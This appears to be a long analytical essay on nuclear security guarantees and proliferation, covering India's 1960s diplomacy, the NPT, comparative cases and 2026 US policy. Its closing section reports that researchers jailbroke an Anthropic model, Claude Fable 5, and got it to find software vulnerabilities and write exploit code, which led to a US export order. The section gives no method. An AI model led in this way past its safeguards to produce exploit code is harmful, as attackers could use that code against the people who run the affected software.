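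Kennedy never had to decide, because China announced a ceasefire and withdrawal just before midnight on 20 November. Riedel, a former CIA officer, thinks Kennedy would almost certainly have said yes, and points out that American, British, Australian and Canadian aircraft practised the same kind of air defence in India in 1963. History in Pieces doubts that many people in Washington seriously considered sending pilots to fight China. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India* (1962), which answered Nehru's first letter, offered at least 12 transport aircraft with American crews and a team to assess the situation, but went no further "on basis of facts now available".

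The 1963 exercise is decent evidence that the Americans were willing to plan for India's defence, but planning after a ceasefire commits a government to much less than sending pilots into a war. Galbraith also wrote that there was "no technical chance" of giving India the protection immediately, because the aircraft were elsewhere. A patron with no forces in the country may arrive too late even if it wants to help.

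Later Indian governments denied that the letters existed. Lal Bahadur Shastri, who succeeded Nehru in 1964, said he had searched the files and found nothing. The Kennedy Library released the full texts in 2010.

### Bhabha's cheap bomb

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic energy programme, said on national radio eight days after the Chinese test that 50 atomic bombs would cost less than 100 million rupees, about $21 million at the time. James Barnett estimated that the Chinese programme cost $2.5 billion, about 120 times as much.

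The two figures measure different things. Bhabha had taken his from American estimates of the cost of supplying nuclear explosives for civil engineering, such as digging canals. Those estimates left out the reactors, the plutonium plant and any means of delivering the bombs. India already had a research reactor from Canada and had just built a plant near Bombay to separate plutonium, so its first bombs would indeed have been cheaper than China's. But delivery would have been expensive, and Riedel notes that India did not announce a missile that could reach Beijing until 2012.

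The low figure helped members of parliament who wanted a bomb, including some in Shastri's own Congress party. Shastri opposed one, partly because India was short of food and money. He compromised by letting Bhabha study an underground explosion for peaceful purposes, which would teach Indian scientists most of what they needed to make a weapon. He also sought foreign protection. In London that December, he suggested to Harold Wilson that the nuclear powers should protect countries without nuclear weapons.

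President Johnson had already promised countries that did not seek their own nuclear weapons "strong support" against nuclear blackmail. His officials took India's approaches seriously but disagreed about them. According to the National Security Archive, the embassy in New Delhi was sympathetic, while the Pentagon opposed any commitment that would alienate Pakistan, an American ally and India's other enemy. When India and Pakistan went to war in September 1965, the United States stopped military aid to both.

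### What Jha asked for in 1967

Shastri and Bhabha both died in January 1966. The new prime minister, Nehru's daughter Indira Gandhi, sent her secretary, L. K. Jha, to Moscow, Paris, Washington and London in April 1967. In Jha (1967), in *Telegram from L.K. Jha, 'Nuclear Security'*, his top-secret account of the talks, he lists what India told the State Department it wanted. The guarantee should:

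- cover nuclear blackmail as well as nuclear attack;
- be convincing enough to deter an attacker and reassure the public;
- come from as many nuclear powers as possible, and at least from the United States and the Soviet Union;
- lead to action as soon as a threat began to develop;
- lead to prompt action after an attack, with the UN Security Council considering the matter afterwards;
- apply whatever the merits of the dispute.

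This was more than the NATO treaty promised its members. India wanted action even if it had started the quarrel, which would have exposed its patrons to entrapment. India also offered very little in return. P. N. Haksar, one of Gandhi's officials, briefed her for questions in parliament about the trip. He wrote in *Draft Reply to Starred Question No. 341* (1967) that India had not promised to sign the NPT in exchange for a guarantee.

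The Soviet Union supplied a draft declaration and then revised it to meet some Indian objections. Jha still disliked the wording, which said that the nuclear-armed permanent members of the Security Council "will have to act immediately". He wanted the Soviet Union to say that it would act itself.

The difference matters if each superpower might wait for the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a 30 percent chance of being willing to help India against China, and that the two decide independently. India then has a 51 percent chance of getting help if either would act alone, but a 9 percent chance if each will act only alongside the other.

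Jha drafted a text that combined the Soviet and American versions and had each government promise categorically to act. The Soviet Foreign Ministry rejected his draft without giving specific objections. Johnson and McNamara liked the idea of a guarantee, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not want to ask the Senate to approve a new commitment. Jha suggested that the nuclear powers make declarations within the UN Charter and that the General Assembly endorse them, and McNamara was inclined to agree.

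Jha wrote that if China attacked India in the near future, both superpowers would take the strongest possible action, "guarantee or no guarantee". The French thought so too. But Jha argued that nobody would promise the same to every country, at all times and in all circumstances, so a promise to everyone would have to be much weaker.

India could hardly ask for a promise to itself alone, because getting one from both superpowers would have looked like joining two alliances at once. According to Haksar's brief, the talks were not meant to produce such a promise, and India wanted to make nuclear attacks on non-nuclear countries unlawful, as treaties had done for poison gas. India's non-alignment therefore pushed it towards the kind of guarantee its own envoy expected to be weakest.

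In September the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that American officials had persuaded India's deputy prime minister, Morarji Desai, that a joint guarantee was impractical and that the Soviet Union had rejected the idea. According to the National Security Archive, however, American and Soviet officials were still discussing guarantees later that year, hoping to get India to sign the NPT. They reached no agreement with India, partly because the Indians had concluded that such promises would not make them safe.

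### Resolution 255

The three nuclear powers that supported the NPT eventually offered a general assurance through the UN Security Council, which adopted *Resolution 255 (1968)* on 19 June 1968. The resolution recognised that a nuclear attack or threat against any state without nuclear weapons would require the Council's nuclear-armed permanent members to act immediately under the Charter. It also welcomed the intention of "certain States" to help victims, but only those that had joined the NPT. Ten members voted in favour and none against, while India, Pakistan, France, Algeria and Brazil abstained.

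Husain (1968), in *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'*, had already reviewed the draft for the Indian government that April. He found that it declared an intention without binding anyone, and added nothing to what the Charter already required. Nobody had defined "aggression", and a veto could stop the Council from acting. The nuclear powers had not promised to refrain from using nuclear weapons against countries that had none. They would decide for themselves whether blackmail or an attack had occurred and what to do about it.

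The veto soon became a worse problem. In 1968 the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat on the Council. The communist government took it over in October 1971, and the country India feared could then block any Council action.

Edward Heath, leader of the British opposition, had the opposite worry about the assurance. On the day of the vote, he asked in the House of Commons whether Britain had taken on a worldwide nuclear commitment, "apparently on an automatic basis" (Hansard, 1968). Husain read the text more accurately, but Heath's question shows why the promise was vague. A stronger one would have been hard to defend in the parliaments of the countries making it.

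Husain advised against voting no, because the assurance might help in the unlikely event of a Chinese nuclear threat. Haksar (1968), in *Instructions to India’s Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, told India's delegation to vote for the first paragraph, which covered every non-nuclear state, and to abstain on the second, which covered only parties to the treaty.

### Why India refused the treaty

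India publicly objected that the NPT was discriminatory. The treaty recognised as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had tested a bomb before 1 January 1967, which included China and permanently excluded India. Only countries without bombs had to accept inspections, while the others could keep adding to their arsenals (vertical proliferation). *NPT@50*, from IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi, recounts that India also objected to an American offer to supply peaceful nuclear explosions as a commercial service, calling the idea "atomic apartheid".

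India made some of these arguments partly for show. Husain told his government that its position on vertical proliferation was "purely tactical" and convinced few people. Both superpowers had told India privately that they had to stay ahead of China as long as China threatened India and others. Husain also thought the distinction between peaceful and military explosions was scientifically untenable.

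He also advised Indian diplomats to mention the Chinese threat without overplaying it, because the nuclear powers might otherwise offer better assurances and expect India to sign the treaty. Too much talk of the threat might also strengthen the demand at home for a bomb. By April 1968, then, India was no longer considering signing the treaty in exchange for a guarantee.

But the complaint about status was more than a tactic. Long before anyone proposed the NPT, India had refused to sign the 1951 peace treaty with Japan because it considered the treaty unequal, and Haksar compared the two. He also objected on security grounds, since the NPT would restrict India but not its main enemy, China, which would not sign. Haksar wrote that India had as much right to nuclear weapons as anyone else, but that having them was "neither necessary nor desirable".

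Vikram Sarabhai, Bhabha's successor, had told McNamara much the same in April 1967. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, he called the treaty "not saleable" in India and said he hoped the Americans would not take India's refusal as a sign that it secretly wanted to build a bomb.

West German and Japanese politicians also resented their permanent lower rank, but unlike India, their countries had an American defence commitment that building a bomb would have put at risk.

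### Protection that nobody had promised

The political scientist Andrew Kennedy argues in *India's Nuclear Odyssey* that India did get protection in the 1960s and 1970s, but without a treaty. Both superpowers implicitly supported India against China, which made a bomb less urgent. The Indian documents support him. Jha expected both superpowers to act with or without a guarantee, and Husain reported their private remarks about keeping ahead of China.

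Implicit protection lasts only as long as the patron has its own quarrel with the enemy. In 1962 John F. Kennedy agreed to send an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal to help India. In July 1971 the United States revealed that Nixon would visit China. That August India signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union, in which the two governments agreed to consult immediately if anyone attacked or threatened either one. In December, during India's war with Pakistan over what became Bangladesh, Nixon sent a carrier into the same bay to put pressure on India.

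The Soviet treaty left India with one protector against China. In Andrew Kennedy's account, this protection weakened in the late 1980s as the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev repaired relations with China. Rajiv Gandhi, who had succeeded his mother Indira as prime minister, proposed a plan for worldwide nuclear disarmament in 1988, but it failed. India then built an undeclared arsenal and moved towards a more open one after the Soviet Union collapsed.

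The 1974 test does not fit this explanation well. Indira Gandhi approved the preparations in 1972, only a year after the Soviet treaty, when India should have felt relatively safe. The explanation better fits the years after the test, when India could have built an arsenal but did not.

By the late 1980s Pakistan was close to having a bomb, with Chinese help, so India faced a new nuclear threat just as Soviet support was weakening. Either could explain India's undeclared arsenal. China was behind both problems, and the Indian government cited the 1962 war and Chinese support for Pakistan's programme when it defended the 1998 tests.

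Debs and Monteiro, in *Nuclear Politics*, put India among states with "loose alliances". They argue that a weak state usually gets the bomb only if it has a powerful ally that will not reliably protect it in future and cannot effectively threaten to abandon it now. A strong state can do without an ally's protection because its enemies are afraid to attack the programme. India fits this argument fairly well. The Soviet Union had promised only to consult with India, so it had little protection to threaten to withdraw, and Pakistan was too weak to stop an Indian programme by force.

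### Politicians, scientists and national identity

Other scholars doubt that security explains the timing of the tests. The political scientist Scott Sagan points out that India did not test until ten years after China did. In May 1974 Indira Gandhi was facing high inflation, mass protests and a national railway strike, and the test made her more popular for a while. But she had approved the preparations in 1972, before most of this trouble, so domestic politics can better explain why she welcomed a test in 1974 than why India was ready for one.

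India's scientists had prepared the nuclear capability, and Bhabha had campaigned for it. Perkovich (2001), in *India's Nuclear Bomb*, gives him and his successors a large role. Sondhi, reviewing the book in *The Road to Pokharan*, jokes that its India is "a bureaucracy in possession of a civilization". Perkovich wrote that the scientists had no national security strategy to guide them in the later 1960s. The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* disputes this, citing letters between scientists and the prime minister's office and signs that officials were worried about China.

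The choice of scientist mattered. Sarabhai opposed nuclear weapons and stopped the work Shastri had allowed on a nuclear explosion. After he died in December 1971, colleagues who favoured a test ran the programme, and Gandhi approved one the next year. But the scientists needed the prime minister's approval, and three prime ministers had withheld it for as long as they wanted.

Jacques Hymans argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that most leaders do not want the bomb, even if their countries face threats and have the technology. Those who do tend to be what he calls oppositional nationalists, who see a foreign country as an enemy with which they have nothing in common and believe their own nation is at least its equal. Fear makes the bomb seem urgent, and pride makes them confident that they can build it and handle the consequences. Hymans codes leaders' speeches for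 these attitudes. He finds the combination in Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), who became prime minister in March 1998 and ordered nuclear tests within two months.

The speed of Vajpayee's decision supports Hymans, since India's security had not changed much that spring. But Vajpayee had bombs to test only because earlier governments had built them. P. V. Narasimha Rao, a Congress prime minister, had prepared a test in 1995 and called it off after American satellites detected the work and the United States objected. A treaty banning all nuclear tests was also close to completion by then, and Indian officials feared losing their last chance to test.

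Hymans's account therefore best explains the decision to test openly, and Andrew Kennedy's best explains the arsenal that already existed. Winning votes probably mattered less, since more than half of the respondents in a survey after the 1999 election had not heard of the tests.

### What the tests cost

India called its nuclear explosion of 18 May 1974 peaceful. Canada, which had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium for peaceful purposes only, ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls. In 1978 the US Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear plants to inspectors, which eventually stopped American fuel for the power station at Tarapur. Indian engineers had to finish or copy foreign reactor designs on their own, and the country had little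 good uranium. By 2008 its reactors were running at about half capacity for lack of fuel.

India carried out five more nuclear explosions in May 1998. Perkovich notes that 149 countries had signed the ban on testing by then. Vajpayee compared the explosions to the "experiment" of 1974 when he announced the first of them, according to IIAS's *The return of Dr Strangelove*. This time India openly called itself a nuclear-weapon state, and Pakistan tested its own weapons before the end of the month.

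American law required President Bill Clinton to stop most aid, arms sales and government credit to India and to oppose World Bank loans for anything but basic needs. Japan, a major donor, froze new loans. India made up part of the shortfall that August by selling $4.2 billion of bonds to Indians living abroad. Clinton eased some of the sanctions within months, and George W. Bush lifted most of the rest soon after the September 11, 2001, attacks, when he needed help in the region.

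The limits on nuclear trade lasted longer. In July 2005 Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed in outline that India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civilian plants to inspectors. In return, India could buy reactors and fuel. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India in September 2008, 34 years after the test that led to the group's creation. The United States and India signed their final agreement that October.

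India kept its weapons, left eight power reactors closed to inspectors and did not sign the NPT. By then it was much richer than in 1974, and the Bush administration wanted it as a counterweight to China. India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, but China has opposed its membership.

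## What separated the states that relied on protection from those that did not

West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which relied on protection, each had a defence treaty with a nuclear power. France and China also had one when they started work on a bomb, so a treaty can't be what separated the two groups. India was the only one of the six states without one. The table compares the six on this and seven other conditions, in the years when each made its main decisions: 1954–69 for West Germany, 1964–76 for Japan, 1970–76 for South Korea, 1954–63 for France, 1955–64 for China and 1964–74 for India.

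| Condition | West Germany | Japan | South Korea | France | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal defence treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patron's troops on the territory | Very many | Yes, mainly air and naval | Yes, but a third left in 1971 | Bases only | None after 1955 | None |
| Threat shared with the patron | Yes | Mostly, until 1971 | Yes | In Europe, but not at Suez | Until about 1959 | China yes, Pakistan no |
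| Say over nuclear planning | Second key, later a planning group | Over bases only | None | Talks, no veto | None | None |
| Economic and technological dependence | Low by the 1960s | High for uranium | Very high | Low | Very high until 1960 | Moderate |
| Exposure to preventive attack | High | High | High | Low | High | Low |
| Legal limits after defeat | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Claim to great-power rank | Muted | Muted | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

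### Which conditions divide the groups

Only the claim to great-power rank separates the states that built weapons from those that relied on protection in all six cases. French, Chinese and Indian leaders thought their countries belonged among the leading powers and said so. Many West German and Japanese politicians also resented a permanent lower rank, but their countries had recently lost a war and they had good reason not to alarm neighbouring states.

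This deserves little weight. Ambition is easy to see in a state once it has a bomb, and Britain claimed the same rank while accepting American missiles. A table with so few countries and so many conditions can also produce false patterns by chance. If coin tosses decided eight yes-or-no conditions for six countries, each condition would have a 2 in 64 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, and the chance that at least one would do so would be about 22 percent.

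Two other conditions nearly separate the two groups. American forces were present in all three states that relied on protection, while China and India had no patron's troops for most or all of the period. But France hosted American bases while it built its bomb. Exposure to preventive attack fits every country except China. That exception weakens the explanation, because China is the only one of the six whose nuclear plants the United States is known to have considered attacking.

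The other explanations fit the cases less well. South Korea's economic dependence let the United States use a reactor loan as leverage to stop its weapons program, but West Germany held back even when it was rich, and China went ahead after losing the foreign technology it had relied on. Having a say in nuclear planning seems to have mattered less than West German complaints suggest, since Japan and South Korea had almost no say and still built no weapons. Legal limits stemming from defeat in war cannot explain South Korea's restraint, because it had none, and those on West Germany and Japan were loose. Adenauer's promise not to make nuclear weapons applied only on German soil, and Kishi thought Japan's constitution did not rule them out.

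The six decisions make more sense together if one asks what each state stood to lose by building. Let *v* be the value its government placed on the protection it had, and let *q* be the chance that building a bomb would cost it that protection. The expected loss is then:

*q* × *v*

Both numbers were high for West Germany and South Korea. They were probably high for Japan too, and the study that Sato commissioned warned that a weapons programme would provoke the United States. France valued the American troops in Germany, but the United States could hardly stop protecting France while it was defending West Germany, so *q* was low. For China, *q* turned out to be high, but Mao placed little value on the Soviet promise. India had been promised almost nothing, and the help it expected from the superpowers depended more on their own disputes with China than on anything India did.

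Nobody measured these numbers at the time, and they are easy to assign once the outcome is known. But they explain why good protection did not always produce restraint. France built its own weapons even though it had some of the best protection of the six and was in little danger of losing it.

### Four theories and their worst cases

Debs and Monteiro apply a similar theory to India. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs 2014) explains proliferation by a state's willingness to build the bomb, which a reliable ally removes, and its opportunity to do so, which comes from its own strength or an ally's protection. The states that get the bomb should therefore be powerful states and weak states whose allies do not guarantee at least some of their key security goals.

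The theory fits West Germany and South Korea well, and Monteiro and Debs examine both in detail. But the phrase "at least some" is too broad. It lets the theory cover France, because the United States would not support French aims in Indochina or Egypt, but every ally has some aim its patron won't fight for. The United States would not have fought to reunite Germany, so the theory could have explained a West German bomb just as easily.

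China fits the theory worst. In 1955 it was a weak state whose patron would not help it take Taiwan, and the theory predicts that such a state will build nuclear weapons. After 1960 it had no patron to shelter it and a much stronger enemy was discussing an attack, so it should have lacked the opportunity to build them, yet it tested a bomb in 1964. China may have been a strong state, since its army had fought the Americans to a stalemate in Korea, but then the theory needs a measure of strength that doesn't depend on knowing whether anyone attacked.

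The political scientist Avery Goldstein began with a puzzle raised by Olson and Zeckhauser's theory. Britain, France and China had strong reason to free-ride in the early Cold War, because each had a superpower partner with an arsenal large enough to cover it, yet all three built their own nuclear forces. Goldstein argued that second-rank powers discounted promises that nobody could enforce. He concluded that security guarantees were unlikely to discourage more states from building nuclear weapons.

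Goldstein's evidence on China helps correct the last row of the table. *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (Narang 2014) cites it against the view that smaller nuclear powers wanted the bomb as a status symbol. But Goldstein chose three states that had all built the bomb, so his cases can't show what set them apart from states that had the same doubts and held back. West Germany, which never built one, fits his explanation worst. It was a second-rank power with advanced industry, it was closer to the Soviet army than France was, and its leaders doubted the American promise of protection for years.

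Lanoszka has a narrower theory. He argues that troop withdrawals turn an ally's doubts about protection into interest in nuclear weapons, and that the ally's economic dependence gives the patron its best means of reversing that interest. His main practical conclusion is that preventing this interest is easier than ending it.

Lanoszka (2015), in *Do Allies Really Free Ride?*, links allies' pursuit of nuclear weapons to American troop withdrawals. The dates fit this argument in West Germany in 1956 and South Korea in 1970. Japan fits less well, because it wanted American ground troops to leave, and its dependence on American uranium did not stop the Tokai plant. France fits even less well, because the Americans kept their divisions in Europe while France moved from research to a fixed test date. Lanoszka himself traces French distrust to Suez and to the American refusal to use nuclear weapons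 in Indochina, neither of which involved a troop withdrawal from Europe.

Scott Sagan offers three models of why states build or forgo nuclear weapons. In the security model, states build bombs to answer threats. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves particular politicians, scientists or officers. In the norms model, states build the bomb because they see it as something a modern and important state should have, or forgo it because they think a responsible state should. China illustrates the security model well, as India's long reliance on Bhabha and his successors does the domestic politics model and de Gaulle's idea of France does the norms model.

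It is hard to find a country that fits none of the three models, but South Korea comes closest. The security model explains why Park wanted a bomb, and Ford's promise to keep American troops in place gave him some reason to stop. But North Korea was no less dangerous in January 1976 than it had been in October 1975, when Park's government was still refusing to cancel the French plant. The risk to his reactors had grown in those months. All three models mainly explain why a government wants nuclear weapons, but Park gave up the plant because a supplier had made keeping it too risky.

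### Why the statistical studies disagree

Six well-known cases can't show how often protection works, so political scientists have collected data on many countries over many years, including the large majority that never tried to build a bomb.

Singh and Way (2004) found in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* that states were more likely to move towards a bomb if they were economically developed, faced external threats, lacked a great-power guarantee and were poorly integrated into the world economy. They divided the path to a bomb into three stages, from exploring the idea to pursuing a weapon to having one. They used hazard models to estimate a state's chance of taking a step in a given year if it had not already done so, and multinomial logit to estimate how each condition changed the odds of being at one stage instead of another.

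Studies disagree about whether nuclear umbrellas make states less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Narang, reviewing this literature, reports that Singh and Way, and Jo and Gartzke (2007), found that a defence pact with a nuclear power made a state less likely to acquire a bomb. Neither pair found a statistically significant effect on whether a state pursued one. Other researchers, including Fuhrmann (2009) and Müller and Schmidt (2010), found that protected states were more likely to start a programme or acquire a weapon.

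Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, then made guarantees their main subject. They combined statistics with a close look at South Korea between the late 1960s and the middle of the 1980s, and concluded that guarantees significantly reduce proliferation. According to Narang, they found this effect at all three stages. South Korea is an odd case to support that conclusion, since it was already protected by a US treaty, troops and warheads when Park started his programme. It supports them better as evidence of what happens when a guarantee weakens.

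West Germany and South Korea both took part in weapons projects while they had a treaty, and neither got a bomb. If most allies followed this pattern, protection would affect whether states acquired weapons but not whether they pursued them. It may then work less by removing the wish for a bomb than by giving the patron something to bargain with later, which would be closer to Gerzhoy's account of coercion than to simple reassurance.

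The researchers disagree partly because they used different countries, years and methods. Narang adds that most of the estimates suggest less proliferation but are too imprecise to rule out no effect. Selection is a deeper problem, because patrons tend to protect states in danger, which are also the states most tempted to build a bomb.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Take 100 endangered states and 100 safe ones, and suppose that safe states never seek a bomb. Endangered states seek one 20 percent of the time without a patron and 10 percent of the time with one, so protection halves the risk. Now let patrons protect 80 of the endangered states and 10 of the safe ones:

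- Of the 90 protected states, 8 seek a bomb, or about 9 percent.
- Of the 110 unprotected states, 4 seek a bomb, or under 4 percent.

In a simple comparison, protection would appear to more than double the risk. Researchers try to control for threat, but their measures of it are crude. Selection can also make protection look more effective than it is. For example, the assurance in Resolution 255 went only to states that had joined the NPT and had therefore already agreed to do without a bomb.

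There are also very few bomb builders to study. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up. Four of them, Britain, France, China and North Korea, had a defence treaty with a nuclear power when they first tested a weapon. If a researcher decides that the Soviet promise to China was worthless by 1964, that one judgement reduces the number of protected builders by a quarter, from four to three.

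That judgement is unavoidable because most of these studies record only whether a formal defence pact existed, which Sukin considers an inadequate measure. The measure gives France and West Germany the same score in 1958 and counts China as protected in 1969, when Mao was preparing for a Soviet nuclear strike.

Narang compared defence pacts from 1950 to 2001 with one another. He found that allies spent less on defence and were less likely to pursue a bomb when their treaty defined more precisely when it applied and the two militaries had built more joint institutions. He argues that such arrangements are hard to negotiate and maintain, so a patron that accepts them probably intends to keep its promises. The idea is sensible, but NATO had more joint institutions than any other American alliance, and it is the one in which two allies built bombs. His introduction also lists South Korea among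 the states that did not pursue nuclear weapons, although it did pursue them under Park.

### Do warheads on an ally's soil help?

More than 20 states have hosted another country's nuclear weapons since 1945. Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* explains why hosting them may not reassure an ally. A commitment can ease an ally's fear of abandonment, but an ally more afraid of entrapment may refuse some kinds of commitment, especially foreign warheads. Japan did roughly this when it accepted the American promise of protection but banned nuclear weapons from its territory.

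In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser used data on foreign nuclear deployments from 1950 to 2000 and found that formal alliances with nuclear states seemed to deter attacks. In a summary published by LSE (2014), they argue that public promises have worked better than stationing weapons abroad, and that the case for keeping American bombs in Europe is therefore weak.

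Their result covers only whether enemies attacked. Healey complained that allies are harder to satisfy than enemies, so a weapon that adds nothing to deterrence might still reassure the country hosting it, though it did not reassure Park.

Selection affects this research too, though in a slightly different way. Nuclear powers seem to have sent weapons abroad mainly to protect allies and extend their own military reach, and only rarely to keep the host from building a bomb. But they chose hosts that looked threatened, and threatened states are more likely to be tempted to build one.

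### Threatening allies and leaving them

A survey can get around some of these problems, because everyone can react to the same imagined events. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign-policy experts and officials from 16 European NATO countries rated their support for a national bomb from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). About half of them were serving or had served in government. They then rated it again under several scenarios, in random order. The average ratings were:

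- 1.88 with no scenario;
- 2.06 if their country doubled its defence spending over five years;
- 2.18 if the American president said the United States would not defend their country unless it spent more;
- 2.35 if the president said the United States would not defend it at all, or was withdrawing all American forces from it.

Threats of abandonment raised the desire for a bomb slightly, and less than actual abandonment did. Even in the worst scenarios, the average stayed well below 3, the neutral point. Nearly half of the respondents called the American alliance the most important reason their government was not seeking nuclear weapons, but many of them evidently thought other reasons would be enough to hold back if the alliance failed.

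The results support Lanoszka on one point, since a troop withdrawal was among the most alarming scenarios, along with an outright refusal to defend the country. They provide little evidence about Gerzhoy's argument, because the hypothetical president was demanding more defence spending, whereas the patrons Gerzhoy describes threaten to abandon an ally if it builds a bomb.

The sample was small and not representative, and people who want the Americans to stay have a reason to exaggerate what would happen if they left. The overall average also combines very different countries. Lithuanians were the only national group of respondents whose average support reached neutral. *NATO's Nuclear Types* (Herzog, Rodriguez and Sukin 2026) likewise found that public opinion on managing the nuclear alliance varied widely among ten NATO members.

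In a 2024 survey of South Korean elites, 53 percent opposed building a national bomb, but a majority said they would support one if an "America First" policy that denigrated allies returned to the White House that November. Donald Trump won the election. In the CSIS survey of June 2026, 75 percent of the South Korean respondents were opposed or uncertain. The surveys reached different people and asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some who expected to change their minds did not.

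### A strategy that omits the umbrella

In the National Defense Strategy released on 23 January 2026, the Pentagon told allies to take care of their own security, according to *Trump's National Defense Strategy declares 'sharp shift'* (Toropin and Bonnell, 2026). The strategy does not mention extended deterrence, a break with every American administration since the Second World War, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). Each Nuclear Posture Review from 2010 to 2022 had said explicitly that protecting allies helps to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report.

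All the alliances remain in force despite the omission, and the strategy still supports modernising American nuclear weapons, according to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*. Its plans for conventional defence may matter more to allies than the omission. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *The United States' 2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) reports that Europeans are to take primary responsibility for their conventional defence, with "critical but more limited" American support. If Lanoszka is right that allies judge the nuclear promise by the American troops that accompany it, reducing the conventional commitment will weaken that promise whether or not the Pentagon intends it.

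He also argues that what Americans call free-riding was partly a bargain, in which allies gave up nuclear weapons and the United States agreed to protect them. On that view, the United States is now asking allies to do more to defend themselves while still expecting them not to have nuclear weapons.

Some Americans would drop that expectation too. They favour "friendly proliferation", in which the United States would let certain allies get nuclear weapons, or even help them do so. The idea dates from the 1960s, when William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, objected that the United States could not choose which countries would get the bomb or stay out of their wars.

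CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* (2026) draws on interviews with 42 American experts about US allies acquiring nuclear weapons. Forty said people in their circles often discuss the idea, and 19 thought opinion had become more favourable in the past five or ten years. The report calls the 21 who were opposed the majority, though they are exactly half. Thirty thought a formal change of policy highly unlikely, but seven thought it increasingly plausible that the United States would quietly tolerate an ally's bomb. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, once argued that the balance of power against China must sometimes come before nonproliferation, but in office he has said the United States would "strenuously oppose" allied proliferation, particularly in Europe.

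Supporters of allied proliferation hope that nuclear-armed allies would need less American help and complicate Chinese or Russian planning. Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, doubts that they would need less help. If a nuclear-armed Japan fought China over disputed territory, he argues, it would still expect American support, and China would plan to strike American forces whether or not they had joined in. He also notes that arsenals usually outlast friendships. The United States overlooked Pakistan's bomb in the 1980s to keep its help in Afghanistan, and Pakistan's programme later became a source of technology for North Korea, Iran and Libya.

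American tolerance would reduce *q*, the chance that an ally would lose its protection by building a bomb. Allies would then be in something like the position of France, which could build its bomb while American troops protected it. But their adversaries would be as hostile as ever. Dalton thinks a new nuclear state would remain vulnerable until it had perhaps 100 or more weapons that could survive an attack. Experts in the CSIS interviews thought an ally would need substantial American protection for at least a decade while it built them, which weakens the argument that its bomb would soon save the United States money. Congress has also made sanctions automatic for a state that tests a device, even an ally.

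If the United States tolerated allies building the bomb, it would also weaken their bargaining position. Sato got a promise from Johnson soon after hinting at a Japanese bomb, and Park held out for assurances before he gave up the French plant. Both could bargain because the Americans wanted to stop them. Some of the experts warned that if an ally tried this now, the United States might simply agree to its bomb.

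Dalton lists Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine as friendly states with at least some public debate about nuclear weapons. He suggests that allies may wait for the 2028 American election before deciding whether the old relationship will return. Hedging makes waiting less risky, and hedging may be getting easier because 23 of the 42 experts thought the American policy of denying allies enrichment and reprocessing technology was disappearing.

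## The June 2026 American order that cut allies off from two leading AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order made no exception for allies. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known time the US had applied export controls to a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at the time.

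The United States broke no promise to its allies, just as it had broken none at Suez. The allies had only shared access, meaning they used American models on terms the United States or its companies could set. The public model became available again worldwide on 1 July, but the more powerful one went first to selected American organisations.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few members of Project Glasswing, which lets chosen organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix software flaws. An earlier version, Mythos Preview, had found thousands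 of such flaws. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of organisations with the Preview at roughly 200, including the US government.

Anthropic had given Canada access to Mythos earlier in June (Rieger 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, had helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

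The Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were fighting over that in court. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. His advisers had deliberately kept licences out of the order. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models by letter.

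### From a jailbreak to a worldwide shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get it to do something its safeguards should block. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government and the company disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that exposed minor flaws. Rozenshtein (2026) presents both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and treats the facts as unclear.

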